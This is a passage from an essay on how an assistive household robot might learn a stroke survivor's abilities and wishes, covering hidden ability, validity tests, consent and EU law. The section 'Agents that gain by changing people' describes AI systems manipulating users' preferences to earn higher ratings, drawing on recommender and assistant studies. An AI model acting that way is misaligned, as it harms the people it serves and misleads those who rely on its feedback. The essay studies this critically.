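Suppose g = 6 and H = 20. If he thinks he has an even chance of losing the help (q = 0.5), then qH is 10, which is more than g, so he does better to fail or refuse the test. If he puts the chance at 0.1, qH is 2, and he climbs. The break-even point is q = 0.3. His choice depends on his own estimate of the chance, so a story about a neighbour who lost her carer can be enough to make him hide what he can do.

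Hiding ability makes a failure much less informative but hardly changes what a pass indicates. In the earlier skill test, a failure lowered the probability that he could climb from 50% to 10%. If half of the men who can climb fail on purpose, a failure lowers it only to 37%, while a pass still raises it to 90%. Running the test after he has accepted the assisted trip now adds 0.62 to the value of the robot's decision, down from 1.37. The robot would fit stair lifts for all the men who accept the trip and then fail the test, but 29% of them can climb, compared with 7% when nobody hides ability.

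People can also have a reason to hide inability. A man who fears that his family will move him into a care home may force himself up the stairs once, in pain, and the robot will then overestimate his ability.

### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied the same behaviour at work and call it the ratchet effect. Workers hold back because they expect managers to respond to high output with higher targets or lower rates of pay. The effect is hard to measure in a real workplace because nobody knows how much the workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, therefore began by measuring what people could do when they had no reason to hold back. At a business school in Texas, participants stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods, at 20 cents a letter. Some kept that rate throughout, while others knew from the start that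 high output in the first period would halve their rate in the second.

| Rate in the second period | People | Average output in the first period | Share who finished 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 cents | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| Halved for anyone who finishes more than 29 | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Halved for a whole group of seven if four or more finish more than 29 | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The same group rule, after three minutes of discussion | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

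In the second row, 16 of the 45 people stopped at exactly 28 or 29 letters, compared with one of the 42 people whose pay was safe. The group rule removed nearly all of this holding back, because each person could work at full speed and hope that others would hold back. A company that supplies assistive robots could use a similar rule by basing its decisions about help on the pooled results of many users. But three minutes of talk led many people in the experiment to hold back again, and users of the same service may well talk to each other.

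Holding back also left people less skilled. In the second period, those who had faced the individual rule averaged 39.8 letters, while a group whose pay fell to 10 cents whatever they did averaged 43.6. Cardella and Depew attribute this gap of about 9% to lost practice. A man who avoids the stairs to protect his laundry service may likewise become unable to climb them.

The rule in this experiment was explicit, and each person had only a few dollars at stake. *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) tested workers who did not know they were in an experiment. The manager of a tree-planting firm told his crews that he had not had time to inspect a new block of land. He said he would start them at the usual rate per tree and raise it if they planted fewer trees than on a similar earlier block. Output fell by 19%. The drop was 15% on a block with about five days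 of work and larger on one with ten days, for which the paper gives both 30% and 39.6%. The crews had only 15 and 8 planters, so these figures are rough.

The planters hid more of their ability when they stood to benefit for longer. A household robot may stay for years, which makes H large. On the longer block, average output also stayed below its earlier level after the manager raised the rate. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may not have wanted to reveal that they had misled the firm. A man who has failed a test on purpose has the same problem, because getting better could reveal that he misled the robot. A few weeks of practice on the stairs would give him another way to explain his improvement.

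The size of the effect varies a good deal between workplaces. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Poblete and Brahm, 2026) found that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation at a large drinks company in Chile raised sales by an average of 19%. The greatest loss came from going from little or no ratcheting to some, so a robot should not assume that a small threat to someone's help is harmless. Competition for workers nearly eliminated the effect in the laboratory experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval). The man might similarly have less reason to hide his ability if he could easily get the same help from someone else.

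### A promise he can believe

The robot can lower q by promising that nothing it learns on the stairs will reduce the help the man gets. Cardella and Depew could see people's ability only because some of them had pay that did not depend on it. A promise creates the same condition if the man believes it.

The British government has found this hard to achieve with disability benefits. Workplace Journal's *Disabled benefit claimants given ‘right to try work’ without losing support* (2026) reports that 37% of disabled people and people with health conditions want to work but fear losing financial support. Under rules in force since 30 April 2026, starting a job or volunteering does not by itself lead to a reassessment. But according to the summary in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Right to Try* (2026), information about the job may still count in later assessments.

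The Social Security Advisory Committee, which examines such rules before they take effect, had objected to this. In its report, published in the Department for Work and Pensions' *The Universal Credit, Personal Independence Payment and Employment and Support Allowance* (2026), the committee distinguishes the fear that starting work will trigger a reassessment from the fear that the work will count as evidence of ability whenever a reassessment happens. The new rule addresses only the first fear. One person told the committee, "Right now the safest thing for disabled people to do is nothing."

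The committee proposed a six-month protected period. During that time, officials could begin a reassessment only if they suspected fraud or had evidence unrelated to the work, and what a person managed at work would not normally count by itself as proof of lasting ability. Some people would keep benefits for a while after they had recovered, but the committee considered this cost small. It also doubted the value of early evidence, because people in a new job may push themselves harder than they can sustain. The government accepted both proposals in principle but said they would probably need new primary legislation.

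A household robot could make a similar promise that his help will stay the same for six months, whatever happens on the stairs. The robot would give up little by waiting, because a few early climbs are weak evidence of what he can do every day. But if his insurer can read the robot's log, the insurer has to make the promise too, because the robot cannot keep it alone. The promise should be to keep help available when he asks for it. If the robot kept doing everything for him by default, he could lose the ability that the test had revealed.

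### Checking whether someone is trying

Neuropsychologists, who assess memory and attention, often test people who have money or medication at stake, so they use performance validity tests to check whether someone is making an effort. In a common design, the examiner shows the person 50 pictures, then shows each one again beside a new picture and asks which one they saw before. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right. The probability of getting 18 or fewer by guessing is about 0.03, so a score that low suggests the person knew many of the answers and avoided them.

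Most people who hold back will not score that low. Someone who remembers every picture and deliberately gets 40% of them wrong will score about 30, which is above chance. Even someone who gets 60% wrong on purpose will score above 18 about two times in three. Examiners therefore usually set the threshold much higher. *Validating a Points-Based Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task* (Sturm, 2024) explains that the tasks look difficult but are very easy, so a poor score is suspicious even when it is well above chance. On the Test of Memory Malingering, which has 50 items of this kind, a common threshold is 45.

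Examiners who set a higher threshold catch more people who are holding back, but they also accuse more people who are not. Siegel (2019), in *The Effects of Incentivizing ADHD Related Non-Credible Responding on Neuropsychological Measures*, reports that the most effective tests detect more than 85% of cases. Suppose a test detects 85% and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. If 100 people out of 1,000 are holding back, the test flags 85 of them and 90 honest people, so more than half of the accusations are false. If 220 are holding back, in line with one estimate Siegel cites for psychological evaluations in general, 29% of the accusations are false.

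These errors are likely to affect disabled people disproportionately. Sturm notes that people with psychiatric symptoms tend to do worse on validity tests, and that the right threshold changes with age and with the disorder. Someone may also try hard in an unhelpful way, such as by concentrating on the wrong part of the task. Siegel adds that people can give misleading results by accident, because they are distracted or believe that they are impaired. A low p̂ can therefore look like cheating.

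The people with the most to gain from faking may be the hardest to catch. Siegel asked some of 68 students to fake attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and offered part of that group $10 or a place in a $100 raffle if they succeeded. Most produced convincing symptoms but failed the validity tests. Those offered a prize avoided detection more successfully than those who weren't, although $10 is trivial compared with years of care.

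A household robot would also repeat its checks. Suppose a man's memory has failed completely and he guesses every answer. He has a 3% chance of scoring 18 or below in any one session, but an 82% chance of doing so at least once in a year of weekly sessions. A robot that treated each low score as proof that he was hiding ability would almost certainly accuse him falsely in the end.

These checks also treat the user as a suspect, which can reduce the effort they are meant to measure. Abraham and Krcal (2026), in *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted*, divided responsibility for a manager's earnings unequally between two workers, without changing the workers' own pay. Workers tried less hard when the manager had deliberately given them the smaller share than when a random device had done so. Being trusted had a smaller and less reliable positive effect. This was a laboratory experiment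 with human managers, and people may mind a robot's suspicion less. Still, the robot would usually do better to remove the user's reason for hiding ability than to try to detect the hiding.

### Agents that gain by changing people

A probe can also change what a person wants or does. A question can prompt the action it asks about, help can make someone dependent, and a reward can spoil an activity they used to enjoy. These are side effects, but a robot may also have an incentive to change what the person wants if its designers reward it for satisfying them.

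Suppose the robot's reward is the man's own rating of each afternoon. He rates an afternoon in the workshop at 6. He rates an afternoon of television at 1 for the first ten days and at 9 after that, because he has stopped missing his tools. Over ten days, the workshop earns the robot 60 and television earns it 10. Over thirty days, the workshop earns 180 and television earns 190. A robot that plans a month ahead therefore earns more by letting him lose interest in woodwork. Training for high ratings would favour whatever behaviour leads to them, so the robot could learn to manipulate him without anyone designing it to.

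In experiments with simulated users, the difference can be large. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper from Carroll's group at Berkeley, compared systems that choose what to show people. One was free to change its users' tastes, and the other was penalized for doing so.

| Tastes used to score the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
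|---|---|---|
| Those the users had after the system influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A designer who looked only at the first row would choose the system without the penalty, even though that system's recommendations were worth nothing when judged by its users' original tastes. The penalty reduced the current score by about 30% but made the recommendations much better by both other standards.

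*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any agent whose actions can change what a person finds rewarding. It defines influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. If the robot did nothing, the man's wishes might develop in several ways, each with some probability. The robot influences him if its behaviour changes those probabilities. By this definition, it has influenced a man who would otherwise have kept his interest in woodwork, even if he is now content with television, but not a man who would have lost interest anyway.

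This definition is clear but hard to apply in a home. Nobody can observe what one man would have come to want without the robot. It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing after the robot has carried his tools downstairs for a month, since stopping would change his life too. And a man left alone after a stroke may become isolated and lose interest in everything, so the wishes he would have developed without the robot are not always worth protecting.

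Planning over a shorter period is only a partial remedy. In the television example, a robot that planned ten days ahead would choose the workshop. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans further ahead has more incentive to avoid it.

Relying on approval causes a related problem for assistants with real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed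 relationships and other personal matters. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some people sent messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, because the words did not feel like their own. A rating given during the conversation would miss that regret. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a single conversation seldom reveals what a person does afterward. They could not tell from their data whether the assistant gradually changed what anyone wanted. But the ratings suggest that a household robot should not treat the man's approval as proof that it has not influenced what he wants.

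### Who should judge the change

A robot that never changed anyone's wishes would be a poor therapist or teacher. The man may have lost interest in woodwork because the stroke left his hands clumsy, and a month of practice could bring the interest back. Carroll and colleagues agree that people sometimes use an AI system mainly for its beneficial influence. They compare eight goals that a designer could give an agent whose user's wishes may change, and find a weakness in each. Five of these goals show why it is hard to choose one.

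| What the agent tries to satisfy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | The agent can gain by making him easier to please |
| What he wants at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| What he wanted at the start | The agent may hold him to wishes he would have outgrown |
| What he would have come to want without the agent | The agent has no reason to help him improve on that |
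| Only changes that all his possible selves consider at least as good as no agent | Often the only thing allowed is to do nothing |

The last rule is the most cautious, and it works well when the man asks for practice and is later glad he did it. It is less helpful when his earlier and later judgements conflict. In the next table, zero means he considers the result no better or worse than being left alone.

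| What the robot does | His judgement beforehand | His judgement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Helps him practise on the stairs, as he asked | +2 | +6 |
| Gets him to prefer television to his workshop | −4 | +5 |
| Coaxes him back to a workshop that he says bores him | −4 | +5 |

The rule allows the first and forbids the other two. Many people would object to the second and approve of the third, although the numbers are the same in both. Carroll and colleagues say that in their own examples, too, an influence can seem welcome when the same mathematics is given a different story. The man's ratings before and after are therefore not enough to decide whether the influence is acceptable.

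It helps to look at how the robot caused the change. If the robot got him to prefer television by not mentioning that the workshop was warm, it withheld a fact he needed. If it told him that people often lose interest in old hobbies after a stroke and suggested three visits to see whether he still felt that way, he could weigh the reason and refuse.

The man has the best claim to judge, but he should do so more than once. The robot could ask him in advance whether he would want it to try to revive his interest if he lost it, and ask afterwards whether he was glad it had. Neither answer should automatically override the other. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction. Her first request may reflect her considered view, or she may have changed her mind for good reasons.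 In the man's case, an earlier request would justify inviting him to the workshop again, but not carrying him there against his will. His family can say whether he seems like himself, but they may also prefer whatever makes him easier to look after. The robot should not be the only judge, because its reward may depend on the answer.

### Checking for steering

To find out whether its probes change what the man does, the robot first needs a few weeks of records of his behavior without probes. It then runs the probes, stops, and keeps watching. The handwashing prompter trial alternated phases this way.

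| Trips a week before | During the probes | After they stop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | The probes were producing the trips |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | Something lasting changed, such as his confidence, his habits or his interest |
| Rising from 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | He was already recovering |

The robot records several weeks beforehand because a single average would hide the trend in the third row. The second row is the hardest to interpret. His trips did not return to their old level, but he may have discovered that he could climb, which is the hoped-for result, or the robot may have talked him into a new routine. Stopping the probes shows whether a change lasts, but the robot still has to ask him whether he welcomes it.

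A robot that chooses when to mention the workshop will tend to pick days when he is rested and cheerful, and he might have gone up then anyway. To avoid this, it can toss a coin each day after lunch to decide whether to mention it. Suppose that over 40 days it mentions the workshop on 20, and he goes up on 9 of those days and 3 of the others. If the mentions made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise about 4% of the time. This is fair evidence that the mentions lead to some of his trips.

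The comparison is less clear if the effect of a mention lasts into the next day. If the man hears about the workshop on Monday and goes up on Tuesday, the mention will look useless. The robot could instead randomise whole weeks and ignore the first day or two of each, but it would then have far fewer comparisons. With four weeks of mentions and four without, even the clearest result, in which he goes up more often in every week with mentions than in any week without, would happen by chance one time in 70, and he would have spent two months in the experiment.

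Neither method would reveal a slow change in what he wants. If the robot's remarks gradually put him off woodwork, his interest would fall in weeks with mentions and weeks without them. To detect this, researchers need people whom the robot has not probed. A company with many robots could randomly assign households to start the probes now or in six months, and ask everyone the same few questions about what they enjoy at the start and end of that period. The waiting households would show how people's wishes change when a robot is present but runs no probes, which is close to the baseline that Carroll and colleagues propose. If interest in old hobbies fell by a fifth in the first group and stayed level in the second, the company would know that its probes were changing what people wanted.

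## Consent, burden and legal limits

A company that probes some households and not others is experimenting on its customers. A single robot runs a smaller experiment of the same kind when it decides at random whether to mention the workshop. The man on the ground floor bears the burden of these experiments and may gain nothing from them, so the robot has to take that burden into account, and he has to be able to refuse.

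### Counting the burden

The table shows one way to work out the burdens deducted for three of the probes in the earlier calculations. The figures are illustrative, and he is the best judge of most of them.

| | Question about being carried | Assisted trip | Skill test in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Interruption | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Discomfort and embarrassment | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
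| Physical risk | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Disclosure | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Message that his competence is in doubt | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Physical risk is the chance of an injury multiplied by its harm. If a serious fall counts as 50 and happens in one harness test out of 500, it adds 0.1. The harm from disclosure depends on who sees the result. It is small if the log stays in the house, but if the man's insurer reads the log and may cut his help, it could reach the 10 of the earlier example, which is more than the robot's decision would gain from perfect knowledge of his case. The last row is included because asking a man to prove that he can climb lets him know that someone doubts it.

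Time is the easiest of these burdens to measure, but a robot that measures only time can underestimate the burden of an interruption or even record it as a benefit. Kuo and colleagues' programmers would have needed little more than two minutes a day to read everything the assistant offered, if they had read it all as quickly as they read well-timed suggestions. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had people answer e-mails with and without interruptions. When interrupted, people finished sooner and did the work just as well, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort.

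Repeated questions bother people less if they are short. Eisele and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Sampling Frequency and Questionnaire Length on Perceived Burden, Compliance, and Careless Responding*, sent 163 students a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. The longer questionnaire increased the burden and worsened the data, but sending questionnaires more often did neither. This favours a few brief questions over one long interview, although the students were not being asked about things they could no longer do.

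Physical tests take much longer. The reaching robot needed about two hours over three sessions to measure the use of one arm reliably, and Hafen's most accurate assessment took well over an hour for a single task.

### A weekly budget

Subtracting each probe's burden from its value does not protect the man from a large number of probes. Suppose the robot has 40 questions about his household habits, each worth 0.15 to its decisions and each imposing a burden of 0.1. Each question is worth asking by itself, so the robot would ask all 40 and impose a total burden of 4, as much as eight assisted trips.

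A fixed weekly budget prevents this. Suppose he sets it at 1. In the first week, the robot offers the assisted trip, which uses 0.5 and leaves room for a few questions about other things. If he accepts the trip, the robot can propose the skill test in the second week, which uses that week's whole budget. If he refuses, the test is no longer worth running, and the robot leaves the rest unused. The budget delays the decision about the stair lift by a week, since without it the robot could have run both probes in one afternoon.

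Unused budget should not carry over, or a quiet month would allow four skill tests in one week. Requests for permission should count against the budget because they also interrupt him. The robot should ask him afterwards how much he minded. If the trip bothered him more than the robot had assumed, it should raise its estimate for the next one.

### When to ask for permission

The robot learns most about his ordinary behaviour when he doesn't know which moments it is studying. If it explains everything beforehand, he may climb the stairs to please it or stay downstairs to keep the help he gets. But he cannot refuse to be studied or correct a wrong conclusion if it tells him nothing.

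Asking before every probe gives the person the most control. They can agree to a test on Tuesday and refuse one on Thursday because their knee hurts, and each time they know what they are agreeing to. But for some probes, asking permission has the same effect as the probe itself, as when a robot mentions the workshop by asking "May I mention the workshop today?" Someone who hears several such requests a day may also start agreeing without listening.

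The robot could instead ask once for consent to a class of probes. It might say that for the next two months it would like to try small changes, such as clearing the stairs or mentioning the workshop on some days and not others, and that it will never test him on the stairs without asking first. He would then know about the experiment but not the schedule, so the days with and without a mention would remain comparable. The main objection is that he cannot picture every probe in advance, and "small changes" may come to include things he would have refused. An end date, a list of excluded probes and a word he can say to stop all the probes immediately would help.

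Telling the man only afterwards gives the cleanest measurement. The covert test of arm use works this way, and a patient may be glad to learn from it that his arm is better than he thought. But the man can't refuse a test that has already happened, and deleting the recording does not give him back that choice. He may also wonder what else the robot has staged, and because he lives with it, he can't get away from it as easily as a patient can leave a clinic.

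For harmless probes that place little burden on the person, advance consent seems the best of the three, along with a record he can read whenever he likes. The robot should still ask each time before it holds him, exposes him to a risk of injury or sends a result outside the house.

### Deciding and climbing are different abilities

All of this assumes that the person can understand the request. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* applies when someone may be unable to make a decision. "Capacity" in the Act means the ability to decide, not the physical capacity that therapists measure. Whether someone can climb stairs therefore doesn't show whether they can decide about a stair lift.

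The Act begins with principles that would be good rules for a robot too:

- Others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it.
- They may not treat him as unable to decide until they have taken "all practicable steps" to help him, without success.
- They may not treat him as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise.
- If he does lack capacity, they must act in his best interests, and consider whether something less restrictive would serve the purpose as well.

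Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that mental capacity depends on the decision and on when it is made. A person might be able to choose supper but not decide whether to install a stair lift, or be able to make both decisions in the morning but neither when tired.

The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest two practicable steps, making sure the person is somewhere comfortable and involving an expert who can help him express his views. A robot could check that his hearing aid is in, show him a photograph of a lift, and ask one thing at a time. This is like giving graded help on the stairs, but with the decision instead of the climb. If he understands the choice and still turns down a lift that would plainly help him, his refusal does not show that he lacks capacity.

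The handwashing prompter had no such safeguard when the woman declined the soap, and it classified her as unaware of the task. Under the Act's principles, her carers would assume that she could make that decision unless they had better evidence than a skipped step.

Dementia weakens the case for relying on advance consent. A man who agreed in March to two months of small experiments may have forgotten by April, which would make the remaining experiments secret in practice. The robot should explain again in a sentence or two before each probe, and treat pulling away or distress as a refusal. His daughter can consent for him only if she has legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. Without it, the decision depends on whether the probe is in his best interests, which would be hard to argue for a skill test that only makes the robot's capability model more accurate.

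The Act applies to the care of people aged 16 and over, according to Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Parents usually decide for younger children, but a parent's permission does not make an unwilling child's attempt informative. A crying child is not giving full effort, so the robot has both scientific and moral reasons to stop.

Someone who depends on the robot for daily care may understand the request and still not feel free to refuse it. If the robot asks while helping him out of the bath, he may say yes to stay on good terms with it. A relative or a nurse could ask instead, at another time of day, and repeat the promise that his care does not depend on his answer.

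### The European ban on manipulation

If the man lived in Lyon instead of Leeds, the European Union's AI Act would also limit what the robot could do. Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, as well as systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
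|---|---|---|
| Materially distorts the person's behaviour | Required | Required |
| Appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision | Required | Not required |
| Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Required | Required |

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, released in February 2025, includes two examples close to the probes in the stairs case: a toy that gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and a robot that forces older people into activities against their free choice and seriously harms their mental health. Similarly, a robot that kept raising the reward for an unprotected climb could break the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities if it was exploiting the man's disability. Under the guidelines, temporary hardship such as over-indebtedness may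 also count as a vulnerability, which is relevant to paying a poor man to make a painful climb.

Neither ban requires anyone to intend the distortion or the harm. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques by itself, because they can exploit training on human feedback. A robot that learned to turn the man towards television because he gave it higher ratings for doing so could therefore fall under the first ban, but only if it used manipulative techniques, impaired his ability to decide and was likely to harm him significantly.

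The harm condition leaves many practices outside the bans. Suppose the robot secretly rings the telephone on the landing to see whether he starts up the stairs without thinking. He would be acting on a false belief and could fall badly, so the first ban might well apply. If the robot played the same trick but stood behind him with a harness, serious harm would be unlikely and the ban probably would not apply. The Commission says the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. A practice that falls outside Article 5 may still be unlawful under other laws.

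Consent can also affect whether a technique counts as manipulation. In another of the Commission's examples, which it does not regard as manipulation, a system teaches a language by subliminal techniques but tells users this and lets them choose whether to use it. The example supports letting people consent in advance to a class of probes, since the users agree to the method without noticing each use of it. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which reproduces part of the Act's official preamble, adds that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards such as explicit consent. A physiotherapist's stair programme could qualify, but the case would be much weaker for a household robot that tested someone only to improve its own estimates.

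Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that none had announced any action a year after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding either, so nobody yet knows how strictly a regulator or court would treat a household probe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to cover AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. Those additions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and do not affect the stairs case.

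### When an estimate becomes health data

The robot's estimate that he has a 30% chance of climbing the stairs is information about his health, even if no doctor sees it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or some kinds of healthcare.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) reads "health data" broadly. In a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, it held that the seller must tell customers clearly how it will use their health data and ask for their explicit consent. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* explains that a customer's name, delivery address and order details counted as health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. The rule applies whether or not the conclusion drawn from the data about someone's health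 is correct, and whether or not the company intended to draw it.

A capability model is therefore probably health data even when it is wrong. A falling estimate of v may also be health data, because a loss of interest after a stroke can suggest depression. If the robot notes in the wife's file that she has started fetching the man's tools, it may also be recording information about his health.

A man might agree to be tested climbing in a harness but not want the manufacturer to keep the result. If the manufacturer relies on his consent, it must get that consent before it processes the data, and he can withdraw it later. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal and household activities does not cover a company that receives the robot's log. Britain kept similar rules on health data when it left the EU, though its courts do not have to follow the 2024 judgment.

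These rules may loosen, as EU governments agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that includes an exception for sensitive data used to develop and operate AI, with added safeguards. Talks will begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times), so the existing rules still apply.

### When to leave the question open

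Sometimes the robot should not try to find out why he stays downstairs. It should leave the question alone if any of these is true:

- No answer would change what it does next.
- He has already refused, and nothing relevant has changed since.
- A failed attempt could seriously injure him, and no safe version of the test exists.
- He cannot agree freely, or cannot understand the request even with help, and nobody with proper authority has found that the probe would benefit him.
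- Someone who could use the result against him will be able to see it.
- The reason is private. If a widower never goes into his wife's sewing room, a robot has no business running experiments to discover whether the door is too stiff or he can't bear to open it.
- It can help without knowing. A brighter bulb and clear stairs are useful to a man who can climb, and do no harm to one who cannot.

The robot then has to keep treating the question as open. If it estimated a 50% chance that he can climb the stairs, another three months of him staying downstairs should barely change that estimate. It should not change "unknown" to "cannot" just because an empty field in its capability model is inconvenient, or order a lift based on a guess.

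A robot this cautious never probes, so in the earlier example it will leave downstairs the quarter of the men who wanted to use the workshop but could not climb the stairs. It can reduce that number by telling each man once, plainly, that it can take him up or help him practise whenever he asks, and then leaving it to him to raise the subject.
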